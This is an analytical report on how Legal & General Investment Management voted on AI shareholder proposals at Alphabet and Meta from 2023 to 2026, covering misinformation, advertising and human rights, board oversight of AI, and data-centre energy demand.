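# How Legal & General Investment Management voted on AI shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta

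## LGIM's voting process and its published expectations on AI

Legal & General Investment Management (LGIM) is the asset management business of Legal & General, a British insurance, pensions and investment group. It invests for pension plans, institutions and individual savers, and holds shares in Alphabet, the parent company of Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Since 2023, other shareholders have put proposals about AI to a vote at both companies' annual meetings. Most ask the board for a report on a subject such as AI-driven advertising, misinformation, data use or AI's electricity consumption. LGIM decides how to vote its clients' shares on each proposal and publishes its vote afterwards.

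The business managed £1.177 trillion at the end of 2025, according to Funds Europe's *L&G Asset Management*, a trade-press profile. Its name has changed. *Moving the Needle on Net-zero* (2024), a June announcement by Legal & General, still described LGIM as part of the group's asset management division. By August 2025, the profile the group supplied for Fund EcoMarket's *Legal & General Asset Management Ltd*, an entry in a British database of sustainable funds, called the division L&G. The company that issues the documents is still Legal & General Investment Management Ltd, so both names refer to the same voter.

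### Why an index investor votes

Much of the money LGIM invests in shares is in index funds, which hold the companies in a published list, such as the S&P 500, roughly in proportion to their market value. An index manager who dislikes how Meta handles AI mostly can't sell Meta, as an active manager could, because the fund's returns would then drift away from the index that its clients chose. Its remaining options are voting and talking to the company, which investors call stewardship. LGIM wrote in its annual stewardship report, *Active ownership* (2024), that its large index holdings do "not absolve us from making active voting decisions".

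LGIM also calls itself a "universal owner", meaning that its clients own a slice of almost the whole economy. The usual argument is that such an investor benefits little when a company profits by pushing costs onto others, because the investor owns the others too. For example, if an advertising algorithm spreads fraud, LGIM's clients may gain as owners of Meta and lose as owners of the banks that refund the victims. This is a reason to care about AI risks beyond one company's share price, but it doesn't establish how large those costs are or whether a given report would reduce them.

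LGIM is sceptical of divestment, which it describes as "a blunt and often ineffective tool". It treats selling as a last resort, after publishing its expectations, voting against directors, acting jointly with other investors, announcing votes in advance and filing its own proposals. Some of its funds exclude companies on grounds such as climate inaction, controversial weapons, thermal coal and persistent breaches of the United Nations Global Compact (a set of principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption). AI wasn't among the grounds LGIM listed for 2023. LGIM's reluctance to sell weakens its bargaining position, because Alphabet and Meta know that an index investor is unlikely to leave.

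### How a US shareholder proposal works

Under Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a fairly small shareholder can put a proposal on a company's ballot. For the 2023 to 2025 meetings, the filer needed to have held shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The proposal and its supporting argument can total at most 500 words. The company can try to keep the proposal off the ballot, for example by arguing that it interferes in ordinary business or that the company already does what the filer wants.

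If the proposal survives, the company prints it in the proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before the annual meeting, usually with a statement from the board opposing it. Proxy advisers, the firms that research ballots for investors, then publish their recommendations. The two dominant advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, can differ widely. LGIM cites figures from ShareAction, a British responsible-investment charity, showing that ISS backed 78% of a set of environmental and social proposals in 2023, while Glass Lewis backed 36%. LGIM backed 92% of the shareholder resolutions ShareAction reviewed.

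Shareholders then vote, most of them electronically before the meeting. Shareholder proposals seldom win a majority. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reported that support averaged 27.9% in the 2026 season, the highest in recent years, while the number of proposals kept falling.

The board is usually free not to act on a shareholder proposal, even one that wins a majority. American state company law puts directors in charge of the business, and a company can exclude a proposal that would bind them in a way state law doesn't allow. Filers therefore word their proposals as requests, such as "shareholders request that the board report on...". A board that ignores a majority vote takes a risk, because investors and proxy advisers may oppose its directors the following year.

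Votes for a proposal that fails also matter, because they affect whether shareholders can bring it again. A company may refuse a repeat proposal if support in the last vote on the subject was below 5% when shareholders have voted on it once in the past five years, 15% when they have voted twice, or 25% when they have voted three or more times. Support from a large manager can therefore help keep a proposal eligible for another vote, even at a company where it has no prospect of passing. The founders' extra votes at Alphabet and Meta make the higher thresholds hard to reach.

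### From policy to vote

LGIM's Investment Stewardship team decides the votes. It doesn't share reporting lines with the investment desks, which LGIM presents as a guard against conflicts of interest. Legal & General's press release *LGIM dials up engagement on nature, health and AI* (2024) put the team at 26 people, and Fund EcoMarket gives 24 for the end of 2024. In 2023 LGIM voted on 148,794 resolutions at more than 15,580 meetings, or about 5,700 resolutions per person. Nobody can study that many carefully in a year while also meeting companies, so standing instructions must decide most of the votes.

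LGIM calls these instructions its custom voting policy. The team writes detailed rules that vary by country, and LGIM casts its votes through ProxyExchange, an electronic platform that ISS runs. ISS also sells LGIM research and recommendations, but LGIM does not automatically follow the recommendations. Material changes to the policy go through peer review, and independent non-executive directors can challenge them.

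Staff can override the result. They discuss departures from the policy in a voting forum that meets weekly and at other times when necessary. In 2023, for example, LGIM's rules called for a vote against the chair of the card company Mastercard because the company had more than one class of shares. Mastercard explained that the second class made up less than 1% of the total and carried no votes, so it did not disadvantage ordinary shareholders. LGIM then voted for the chair.

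LGIM reports that its votes differed from ISS's recommendations about 13.1% of the time in 2023. This figure is little help in judging how independent LGIM is of ISS on AI proposals, because shareholder proposals of every kind made up only 3,713 of its votes that year, or 2.5% of the total. LGIM could have agreed with ISS on all of them, or on none, and the overall figure would still have been close to 13.1%. LGIM does name shareholder proposals among the areas where it tends to differ from ISS, and the ShareAction figures are consistent with that.

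LGIM's dependence on ISS's voting platform has become riskier. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from an American shareholder advocacy group, describes a federal antitrust probe into ISS and Glass Lewis in November 2025 and a presidential order against proxy advisers' influence a month later. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo then announced that they were cutting ties with proxy advisers. Trouble at ISS would threaten LGIM's access to the platform and some of its research more than its voting policy, which is LGIM's own. In 2023, LGIM had already commissioned exit plans for several essential outside services, including ISS's.

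A published LGIM vote doesn't cover quite every share the firm manages. LGIM votes "with one voice" wherever it has the authority, but some clients direct their own votes, and certain funds follow separate instructions. LGIM also lends shares in some markets outside the UK and doesn't usually recall them to vote at routine meetings, though it always keeps some shares in each company so that it can register a view.

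LGIM posts its votes on a public website 24 hours after each meeting, in a record that goes back to January 2017. It gives a rationale for every vote against management, and Legal & General's *Sustainable investment through action* repeats this commitment to American clients. Supporting a shareholder proposal that the board opposes is a vote against management, so LGIM explains it. The commitment doesn't cover votes that follow the board's advice, so readers will probably learn more about why LGIM supported an AI proposal than about why it voted one down.

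### The expectations of October 2023

LGIM set out what it wants from companies on AI in a two-page article in its *CIO autumn update* (2023), written by John Hoeppner, its head of US stewardship. He divided companies into those that make AI systems and those that only use them, and said the makers would face more scrutiny because they will carry more of the liabilities. Alphabet and Meta are both makers. He called these requests "baseline expectations" and suggested that companies devote resources to them in proportion to their risks.

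On governance, LGIM asks each company to "name a board member or committee accountable for AI risk oversight and strategy". It also wants the board to be educated at least once a year on the AI risks of the company's own business, perhaps with help from outside experts.

LGIM's list of expectations on risk management is longer. It says companies should assess the safety of their products, including human rights, across the business cycle, both upstream and downstream, for example the data that goes into a system and the clients who use it. They should identify high-risk systems and describe what they are doing or plan to do about them. Where the exposure is high, they should consider third-party assessments. They should also seek the views of outside groups and civil society on high-risk systems, and give people a reasonable way to complain or obtain a remedy when AI harms them.

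LGIM also wants AI systems to be explainable, meaning that the board and the relevant business functions can describe "inputs, processes and outputs". This standard is modest compared with that of researchers who study explainability, who usually want to know why a model produced a particular answer. A board could give a fair account of a chatbot's training data, testing and uses even if nobody at the company knew why it gave a particular answer.

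On transparency, LGIM expects companies to "disclose governance policies and risk processes on a regular basis" and to make clear to customers or civil society when a service uses AI. It sets no format, metric or deadline for either. Hoeppner admitted that LGIM would at first find it hard to tell whether companies were meeting the expectations, because they disclosed so little. That admission is probably the best guide to LGIM's attitude to proposals that ask for reports, since the reports would give it the information it needs to check.

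LGIM seems to have kept the wording it published in October 2023. Its 2024 stewardship report restated the list without the request to consult civil society on high-risk systems, but LGIM introduced that version as a summary, so the omission may not reflect a change in policy. Legal & General's *Governance*, a later web page with figures for 2024, calls the 2023 text the firm's "initial expectations" and keeps the same three themes. In February 2026 Majority Action was still quoting the October 2023 wording as the firm's current position. Hoeppner had written that the expectations would evolve, but if LGIM has revised them, the change has attracted little notice.

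LGIM was early in publishing such a list in 2023. Sodali's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026), a consultancy's review of 65 large managers, found that 26 had explicit expectations on AI governance by August 2026. Unlike a few other investors, though, LGIM did not say how its expectations would affect its votes. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, says in its voting policy that it will consider opposing the responsible director if AI has caused egregious social harm and was inadequately governed. It will also consider supporting shareholder resolutions on AI reporting, human rights risks and misinformation. Hoeppner promised only that LGIM would "escalate our engagement" with companies that fall short. LGIM's *Global corporate governance and responsible investment policy* (2024), the general statement of how it votes, has headings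 for cybersecurity, nutrition and antimicrobial resistance but none for AI.

LGIM's published expectations are useful for judging its votes but poor at predicting them. LGIM could oppose a proposal on AI oversight without breaking any promise in the text, for instance because it thought the wording too prescriptive or the company's existing disclosure good enough. The expectations also fit some proposals better than others. A request for a report on how a board oversees AI matches the list almost item by item. The expectations cover misinformation less directly, through the demand for product risk assessments and Hoeppner's mention of "trust in the information environment" as one of the things at risk. The list does not mention electricity or emissions, so LGIM has to base a vote on AI's energy demand on its climate policies.

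For proposals on advertising and personal data, the other relevant text is LGIM's human rights policy of December 2023, which doesn't name AI. LGIM (2023) counts privacy and data protection among the human rights topics most relevant to business. It expects companies to avoid taking part in abuses through the "use or design of products/services", which would cover an advertising algorithm. It also asks for board oversight, a process for identifying risks, and remedies that work in practice. These expectations are consistent with a request for a human rights impact assessment, a study of how a company's activity affects people's rights. But LGIM's list of sectors it may concentrate on includes information technology as a labour-intensive industry, with concerns about working conditions and modern slavery in its value chain. The policy's only voting sanction then in force was against directors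 of companies that had spent three consecutive years on LGIM's list of Global Compact violators. LGIM planned a broader voting policy on human rights from 2025.

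## LGIM's recorded votes and reasons, 2023 to 2025

LGIM opposed one of the five AI proposals on the 2024 ballots at Alphabet and Meta, and almost certainly supported the other four. The proposal it opposed would have added AI oversight to the charter of an Alphabet board committee. Stewart and Meng (2025) collected these votes in *Investor Views on AI Oversight*, a study for the research firm Morningstar Sustainalytics that covers 35 asset managers and 15 AI proposals at American companies.

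The sample runs from December 2023 to February 2025, so it misses both companies' annual meetings in 2023 and 2025. British pension schemes also publish some of LGIM's votes, but only a few for each fund. Vindis Group Defined Benefit Pension Scheme's *Implementation Statement* (2025) lists three votes from 2024 for LGIM's North American fund, at Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. Channel Four Television Staff Pension Plan's *Implementation Statement* (2026) lists LGIM's votes only for emerging-market funds. The missing votes should be on LGIM's website.

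In the table, "not found" means that none of these sources gives the information, not that LGIM abstained. Support figures with decimals come from the database of Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), the UN-backed investor network, and whole numbers come from Stewart and Meng. All the figures are raw support, which includes the founders' votes.

| Year | Company and item | Request | LGIM's vote | LGIM's reason | Raw support |
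|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Alphabet | Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 2023 | Alphabet | Disclosure about algorithms | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 2024 | Meta 6 | Report on generative AI misinformation | For | Not found | 16.73% |
| 2024 | Meta 10 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | For | Human rights are a material risk to companies | 14% |
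| 2024 | Alphabet 11 | AI oversight in a committee charter | Against | Existing board structure appears adequate | 7.40% |
| 2024 | Alphabet 12 | Report on generative AI misinformation | For | Disclosure would help shareholders evaluate the company's approach | 18% |
| 2024 | Alphabet 13 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | For (sources conflict) | None reliable | 18.56% |
| 2025 | Meta 10 | Report on deepfake detection and child exploitation | Not found | Not found | 6.45% |
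| 2025 | Meta | Report on AI data use | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 2025 | Alphabet 10 | Report on religious and political bias in generative AI | Not found | Not found | 0.46% |
| 2025 | Alphabet 11 | Report on AI data use | Not found | Not found | 12.37% |
| 2025 | Alphabet 12 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | Not found | Not found | 14.29% |

Stewart and Meng's study is inconsistent about LGIM's vote on Alphabet's item 13. Its table of votes records LGIM in favour, but its selection of managers' reasons lists LGIM among the opponents. The table is very probably right. The reason printed for LGIM under item 13 is the one it gave for item 11, about board structure, and does not fit a request for a human rights assessment. Aberdeen and Aviva, two other British managers, also appear under item 13 with reasons that discuss a committee charter. Someone appears to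 have copied a block of text from one proposal to another.

The study's figures support the same conclusion. The lowest support it gives for any European manager is 43%, which is Schroders' six votes out of 14. Item 13 has to be one of those six, yet the reasons also list Schroders as an opponent. A similar mistake appears in PRI's *Human Rights Assessment of Targeted Ad Policies and Practices at Google Inc*, an entry for an earlier version of the proposal. The reason it prints for an Italian manager's support is about where Google puts its data centres.

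### Targeted advertising

The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian group that represents institutional investors, filed item 13 for the United Church of Canada Pension Plan. The proposal asked for an independent assessment, to be published by June 2025, of how Google's ad targeting affects people's rights. SHARE had been in talks with Alphabet about AI-driven advertising since 2021, according to SHARE's *The investor case for human rights due diligence*.

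PRI's *AI impact on Human Rights Assessment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* sets out the filers' argument. Advertising brought in $224 billion in 2022, about 80% of Alphabet's revenue. Algorithms decide who sees which advertisement, and the filers said that this often leads to discrimination and that tracking people across websites puts their privacy at risk. They also noted that in 2019 Google published a summary of an outside human rights assessment of a tool for recognising celebrities' faces, and they thought that a system affecting billions of people deserved at least as much.

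The filers quoted Alphabet as saying that human rights are "integrated into processes and procedures across the company", with executives overseeing the work. They replied that this didn't explain how the process applied to advertising. The disagreement was more about whether shareholders could check Alphabet's human rights process than about whether it had one.

Meta's item 10 made nearly the same request. According to the text published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024), advertising supplied more than 98% of Facebook's revenue in 2022. LGIM voted for the proposal and wrote that it "supports such risk assessments" because human rights issues are a material risk to companies. This reason is consistent with LGIM's human rights policy, but it would apply equally to a mining company or a clothing retailer. Aberdeen also voted for the proposal and gave a much more specific reason.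 It named privacy violations and algorithmic bias as the risks, acknowledged that Meta had published a human rights report in 2022, and explained what an independent assessment would add. BlackRock, the American asset manager, voted against the proposal because it thought Meta's disclosure was already sufficient or improving, an objection that LGIM's reason doesn't address.

SHARE filed the request at Alphabet for three consecutive years, according to Proxy Preview's *Alphabet's AI-Driven Target Ads Pose Human Rights Risks*. Support in 2025 was about four percentage points lower than in 2024.

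### Misinformation

Alphabet's item 12 and Meta's item 6 were shareholder proposals for an annual report from each board on misinformation and generative AI. The reports would cover the risks to the company and the public, the company's plans to reduce the harm, and how it would measure whether they worked. Open MIC, an American non-profit that organises shareholders on technology issues, co-filed both proposals.

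At Meta, the filers cited the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Mexico and Russia, and the company's record in earlier ones. They also made a newer argument about legal liability for Meta's own AI products. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. According to PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, the filers cited legal experts who doubted that it would cover content made by Meta's own tools. They also noted that Meta had recently split up the team responsible for preventing harm from its AI. Six days before the vote, a letter headed *A message to META investors* (2024) added that Meta had approved AI-generated advertisements in India that broke its own policy.

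Meta's board replied that it had made "significant investments in our safety and security efforts", including content policies, AI tools and partnerships, as quoted in Open MIC's *Generative AI & Disinformation*. This reply described Meta's efforts but not their results, which the proposal had asked about. Open MIC's *Shareholders prepare to vote on handling of generative AI* made the same objection to Alphabet, arguing that without regular reporting backed by metrics, shareholders can't tell how much risk the company has taken on. The objection seems partly sound, but good metrics would be hard to produce because a platform can't easily count the false content it fails to detect.

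LGIM voted for both proposals. At Alphabet it explained that more disclosure "would help shareholders better evaluate the company's approach".

LGIM doesn't support this request at every company. It voted against an almost identical proposal at Microsoft in December 2023 and again in December 2024, when it called Microsoft "a leader in its disclosures, governance processes and mitigation steps". These two votes are better evidence that LGIM exercised judgement than anything it wrote about Alphabet. They suggest that LGIM compared what the companies already published and found Alphabet's and Meta's disclosures insufficient, although it hasn't said which disclosures were missing.

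### Training data and the other 2025 proposals

Item 11 on Alphabet's 2025 ballot was a proposal for a report on the risks of improperly using outside data to build AI systems. In PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the filers argued that developers may want more training data than the public internet can supply, which could tempt them to take it from unethical or illegal sources. The corresponding Meta proposal also dealt with AI data use.

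LGIM did vote for very similar proposals at other companies. It supported one at Microsoft in December 2024, and the Vindis statement records its view that the company faced growing legal and reputational risks over copyright. LGIM thought Microsoft's disclosure on responsible AI was strong in general, but wanted more on how it used other people's material to train language models. In February 2025 LGIM backed a similar request at Apple, saying that investors would benefit from knowing more about how the company uses and governs AI. BlackRock opposed the Microsoft proposal because it considered the existing disclosure sufficient.

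The Microsoft misinformation votes show that LGIM will oppose at one company what it supports at another, so a guess that it voted the same way at Alphabet and Meta a few months later shouldn't be recorded as a vote.

The other two proposals on the 2025 ballots were narrower. PRI's *Report on risks of deepfakes in online child exploitation at Meta* describes a request for a report on Meta's use of software that identifies deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) to combat child exploitation. PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI at Google Inc* covers Alphabet's item 10, on how the board oversees the risk that AI products are biased against religious or political views. Item 10 had the lowest support in the table, at under 0.5%. LGIM had opposed a proposal about viewpoint diversity in Apple's employment policy in February 2024, but that proposal concerned staff,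 so the vote is weak evidence of how LGIM would treat bias in a chatbot.

### The vote against a charter amendment

LGIM's vote on item 11 at Alphabet in 2024 is the hardest to reconcile with its published expectations. The item was a request for the board to amend the charter of its Audit and Compliance Committee. The amendment would have made the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that management fully implemented the company's AI Principles, a set of commitments from 2018. Eight months earlier, LGIM had asked companies to name a board member or committee accountable for AI.

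The charter already listed major risks for the committee to watch. PRI's *Performance Review of Audit and Compliance Committee at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* quotes the list, which includes data privacy, regulation, civil and human rights, and reputation, but not AI. LGIM voted against the amendment because the "existing board structure appears adequate to allow for oversight of the noted concerns".

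There is a reasonable case for LGIM's vote. Most of the harms people worry about from Alphabet's AI fall under one of the listed risks, so the committee could oversee AI without a new mandate. Some supporters of the proposal thought the committee already did. EdenTree, a British manager that voted in favour, said the change would "codify AI oversight already being performed by the audit committee". If so, a committee was already accountable in practice, and the amendment would only have put that in writing. The proposal also went further than LGIM's expectations. Directors normally oversee management, but a duty to ensure complete implementation of the AI Principles could have made the committee answerable for every lapse. LGIM might fairly have objected to that, but its stated reason doesn't mention it.

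The case for amending the charter seems stronger to the extent that LGIM meant it when it asked companies to *name* whoever was accountable, since a charter is the obvious place to do so. Shareholders can know that a structure is adequate "to allow for oversight" without knowing who is responsible if the oversight fails. Aberdeen pointed out that the amendment would need little redrafting and would leave Alphabet free to choose the words.

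Sixteen days earlier, LGIM had also supported a more demanding request, Amazon's item 16, which asked for a new board committee of independent directors to deal with the human rights risks of AI. LGIM said that it "supports sufficient board oversight and education on key engagement themes like artificial intelligence". Among the 15 European managers in Stewart and Meng's sample, only LGIM and the German firm DWS supported Amazon's new committee but opposed Alphabet's amendment. Of the other 13, seven supported both proposals and six opposed both.

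A difference between the companies could explain this. LGIM commented more fully on another Amazon vote at the same meeting, and the Vindis statement reproduces those comments. LGIM said that Amazon's reporting fell short of LGIM's baseline expectations on AI, and asked for more information on internal education about AI. If LGIM had checked Alphabet against the same expectations and found that it met them, the two votes would be consistent. LGIM's one-sentence reason gives no sign of such a check, and Alphabet's charter, at least, did not mention AI.

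Later events exposed a weakness in relying on the existing structure. In October 2025 Alphabet removed civil and human rights from the charters of its audit committee and its risk and compliance committee, according to the filers of a 2026 proposal in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. This was one of the listed risks under which a committee could most plausibly have overseen AI. SHARE (2026), one of the filers, said the board had "eliminated clear accountability" for AI's growing risks. LGIM couldn't have known about the change in June 2024, and the proposed amendment might not have prevented it, since a board can usually remove words it has added to a charter.

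### How LGIM compares with other managers

LGIM supported 11 of the 15 proposals in the sample, or 73%. The European managers averaged 77% and the American ones 30%. LGIM ranks ninth of the 15 Europeans. Those above it include four that supported every AI proposal they voted on (Allianz Global Investors, Amundi, Candriam and Nordea), and those below it include HSBC, UBS and Schroders.

The percentages are a little misleading because Microsoft accounts for four of the 15 proposals and three of LGIM's four votes against. The third Microsoft proposal that LGIM opposed concerned the sale of AI tools for oil and gas production. At the other seven companies, LGIM supported 10 of the 11 proposals and opposed only Alphabet's charter amendment.

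All 15 European managers voted for both misinformation reports and both human rights assessments at Alphabet and Meta, so LGIM's support for these proposals doesn't set it apart from a typical large European manager. The European managers split on the charter amendment, with seven voting for it and eight against.

The contrast with the largest American index managers is much sharper. BlackRock supported one of the 15 proposals, the human rights assessment at Alphabet, and State Street and Vanguard supported none. These firms are mainly index investors too, so the constraints of index investing can't explain the gap. Other American firms, MFS, Fidelity and Principal, voted more like European ones, each backing more than 70% of the proposals they voted on.

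### What the stated reasons can show

Some of LGIM's reasons aren't in its own words. Apart from the opening, its explanation for supporting the misinformation report at Alphabet matches the one Allianz, Candriam and Principal gave for supporting the report at Meta. At the restaurant chain Chipotle, where the proposal was about automation and jobs, LGIM's reason differs from Allianz's only in the British spelling of "labour".

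The most likely common source is the proxy adviser ISS. Its advice on the Meta proposal, which Open MIC quoted, made the same point about "additional disclosure" in slightly different words. LGIM's *Vote Summary Report* (2020) labels its explanations "Blended Rationale". Its entry for the cosmetics company Coty joins a sentence about LGIM's concerns over pay to one in the style of a proxy adviser's report, with no space between them.

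LGIM's use of an adviser's wording doesn't prove that it let the adviser decide its vote. LGIM told the Channel Four scheme that it makes every voting decision itself. According to the Vindis statement, LGIM voted against its proxy adviser's recommendations on 30.32% of resolutions in its North American index fund in 2024, though this figure, like the firm-wide one, covers every kind of resolution. But if the reason for opposing Alphabet's charter amendment also came from an adviser, the mismatch with the Amazon vote might have arisen because LGIM relied on outside analysis at one company and applied its own policy at the other. I don't think the published record can rule this out.

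The short reasons also leave out some of LGIM's considerations. In the longer notes it prepares for clients on "significant" votes, LGIM said that Amazon fell short of LGIM's AI expectations. None of the reasons in Stewart and Meng's selection mentions those expectations by name, so their absence from the reasons for the Alphabet and Meta votes doesn't show that LGIM ignored them.

LGIM's published reasons are most useful where it treats similar proposals differently, as it did with misinformation at Microsoft and Alphabet, because they show which difference LGIM was willing to defend publicly. They are much weaker evidence of why LGIM cares about these issues. LGIM calls itself a universal owner, but its published reasons on these AI proposals concern disclosure, oversight and risks to the individual company. The filers of Alphabet's charter amendment made the universal-owner argument that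 diversified shareholders could bear the costs of Alphabet's AI elsewhere in their portfolios. LGIM voted against the amendment and did not mention this argument in its reason.

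## LGIM's engagement and its 2026 votes on AI's energy demand

LGIM's stewardship report for 2023 has a one-page chapter on AI, headed "Digitisation", with one sentence on its talks with Alphabet and Meta. LGIM wrote that it had engaged with the four largest American technology companies that build AI systems as products, which a footnote lists as Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the page restates LGIM's expectations of October 2023, so it presumably raised those. LGIM didn't record what it asked each company, what the company answered or whether anything changed.

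The word "engaged" is vague because LGIM counts letters and emails as well as meetings. Its stewardship team reported 364 meetings and calls and 2,136 written engagements in 2023. For 2024, Legal & General reports 679 meetings and calls and 3,720 written engagements. Written engagements made up about 85% of the total in both years, and LGIM sent many of them in bulk, for example to the 5,000 or more companies in its climate programme. LGIM may well have met Alphabet and Meta, given their size, but the word "engaged" doesn't establish that it did.

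LGIM did report an answer from Apple, writing in its *Q1 2024 Quarterly engagement report* (2024) that it had met Apple to discuss how the company uses AI and manages the risks, and that Apple wouldn't commit to disclosing more. LGIM announced in advance that it would vote for a shareholder proposal on the subject, which won 37.5% support in February 2024. Perhaps Alphabet and Meta gave similar answers before LGIM voted against their boards a few months later, but the 2023 chapter came out too early to show whether they did.

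Alphabet's removal of human rights from two committee charters in 2025 was a change in the wrong direction from LGIM's point of view.

### Why LGIM's own account is weak evidence of influence

Even if either company had improved its AI disclosure, LGIM's own account would be weak evidence that it caused the change. It is hard to establish the cause even in a much better documented case from 2023. Aegon, an insurer, wanted to move its legal home from the Netherlands to Bermuda, where shareholders would have had weaker rights. LGIM raised objections in early September and then met the chief executive. On 15 September, the day after further talks with LGIM, Aegon announced better terms.

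LGIM's share of the credit is unclear despite the impressive timing, because other investors had also objected and both ISS and Glass Lewis were advising shareholders to vote against the move. The proxy advisers' opposition probably worried Aegon more than any single shareholder did, and LGIM itself credited pressure from "investors and proxy advisers". The Aegon case at least had dates, specific demands and a quick result. LGIM's influence will be much harder to isolate at Alphabet or Meta, where SHARE, Open MIC and many others were asking for similar things.

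LGIM also chooses which cases to publish. Its *Q2 2024 Quarterly engagement report* (2024) does include a failure, describing three years of pressing McDonald's over antibiotics in its meat supply without getting the policy LGIM wanted. But clients use these reports to judge the firm, so LGIM has a reason to prefer cases in which a good outcome followed its efforts. A company that had already planned a change has little reason to correct an investor who takes some credit for it.

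The evidence would be better if a company named LGIM's request as its reason, or if the companies LGIM pressed acted differently from similar ones it didn't press. That comparison is hard to make here because LGIM engaged with all four of the largest AI makers at once.

### Engagement along the data-centre supply chain

LGIM's requests on energy are more specific, although the fullest account of them is second-hand. *L&G Presses Meta for Clearer Climate Plan as AI Power Demand Grows* (Carrilho, 2026), an article on the climate website Net Zero Compare that cites Bloomberg, reported that LGIM's stewardship team has been talking since 2025 to companies involved in AI data centres, including the technology companies that run the largest ones, chip makers, electricity utilities and property companies. The team wants to assess these companies' exposure to the energy and environmental risks of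 AI's growth.

It makes sense for LGIM to talk to all of these companies because Meta decides how much electricity it wants and how soon, but a utility usually decides which power stations to build or keep open. If an investor asked only Meta about a new gas plant, Meta could say that the utility chose it, and the utility could say that it was meeting Meta's demand. LGIM can ask both, because an index investor usually owns shares in both. Carrilho doesn't report what LGIM asked the utilities, chip makers or property companies, or how they replied.

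LGIM wants three things from Meta. The first is a clearer explanation of how the company balances "speed to power", meaning how soon a site can get electricity, against the need for clean, reliable electricity. Data centres can take less time to build than transmission lines or nuclear plants, so a company in a hurry may turn to gas. Meta is moving quickly, with expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, largely for AI.

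LGIM also wants to know how large a part natural gas could play in Meta's supply. Meta says it has matched all of its annual electricity use with clean and renewable energy since 2020, but annual matching doesn't show how much gas power its data centres use. A company can run a data centre on gas power at night and match it with solar power generated elsewhere at noon. Meta has also signed nuclear agreements that it says could support up to 6.6 gigawatts of new and existing capacity by 2035, but these would do little to supply data centres that need power in 2027.

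The last request is about emissions from making servers and other equipment and from building data centres. These belong to Scope 3, the accounting category for emissions that occur in a company's supply chain or when customers use its products. These emissions can rise even if a data centre runs on clean electricity every hour. Meta says it is working on lower-carbon concrete, recycled materials and the reuse of hardware, and LGIM is asking for more detail about that work.

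Carrilho reports no reply from Meta to these requests. In July 2026 Meta left RE100, a group of companies committed to using only renewable electricity, though it says it will keep matching its data centres' consumption with clean energy.

### The 2026 proposals on climate commitments

In 2026 shareholders put nearly identical proposals on AI's energy demand to Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. The filers were the American shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, the Presbyterian Church (USA), Mercy Investments and Trillium Asset Management, according to As You Sow's *Investor Concerns Mount As Big Tech's AI Power Race Threatens Credibility* (2026). *Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), also by As You Sow, names the group and the church as lead filers at Meta. Trillium filed at Alphabet. LGIM has co-filed proposals on other subjects, including the one at McDonald's, but As You Sow doesn't name it as a filer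 of these.

In each proposal, shareholders asked the company to report on how it would meet its existing greenhouse gas commitments, given the growing energy demand from AI and planned data centres. Neither Meta nor Alphabet would have had to adopt a new target or stop building data centres.

The proposals differed more in their arguments than in their requests. In PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, the filers focused on particular power plants. They said a utility in Louisiana intends to build three gas turbines where Meta plans a $27 billion data centre, and that Meta's demand has delayed the closure of a coal plant in Nebraska. They also said emissions from the energy used by Meta's data centres had risen 223% since 2019. That figure presumably leaves out Meta's renewable purchases, since Meta claims those purchases match all its consumption.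 Both claims can be true, so it is fair to ask Meta to explain how they fit together.

At Alphabet the filers concentrated on the company's 2030 targets. According to their figures in PRI's *Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, Alphabet aims to halve emissions from its operations and value chain from their 2019 level, but by 2024 its total emissions had risen to 51% above that level. To meet that target, Alphabet would have to cut its emissions by about two-thirds in six years. It also aims to match its electricity use with carbon-free energy around the clock, a harder standard than Meta's annual matching. The filers suggested that Alphabet publish contingency plans, a stress test of its strategy, its expected emissions path to 2030 and the amount of carbon removal it would need.

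Insurance Journal (2026) reported that all three boards recommended voting against the proposals, arguing that they already made relevant climate disclosures. Meta's board pointed to its existing reporting, its renewable-energy purchases and its wider sustainability strategy. The boards had a point, since the filers at Meta took their emissions figure from Meta's own publications. But those publications mostly describe past emissions, and the filers wanted to know how the companies expected to reach their targets. The boards could have objected more persuasively to publishing forecasts that depend on utilities and regulators.

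LGIM voted for the proposal at Meta on 27 May. According to Carrilho, LGIM's reasons were that generative AI is increasing demand for electricity and water, and that data centres' demand could lead utilities to keep coal and gas plants open for longer, locking in their emissions. The point about water goes beyond the proposal, which covered only greenhouse gases.

These reasons are more informative than those LGIM gave for its 2024 votes, when it backed the misinformation reports without saying which disclosures were missing. In its 2026 engagement requests to Meta, LGIM identified the gaps, which counters the board's claim that existing reporting was sufficient. The argument about utilities also fits LGIM's idea of itself as a universal owner much better, because if a utility delays closing a coal plant to serve Meta, many of the harms fall on people and companies other than Meta.

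The vote fits LGIM's climate policies too. LGIM lists technology and telecoms among 20 "climate-critical" sectors. For pay policies from 2025, it expected companies in those sectors to tie at least 20% of executives' long-term share awards to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. AI's energy demand therefore fell under climate, where LGIM already had detailed rules, while most of its AI expectations concerned subjects where it did not.

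The table lists the known AI proposals at the two companies' 2026 meetings, with the earlier energy proposal at Meta for comparison. "Not found" means the same as in the table of earlier votes.

| Company and year | Request | LGIM's vote | Raw support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, earlier meeting | Plan to offset data centres' energy demand with new renewables or equal emissions cuts | Not found | 3.25% |
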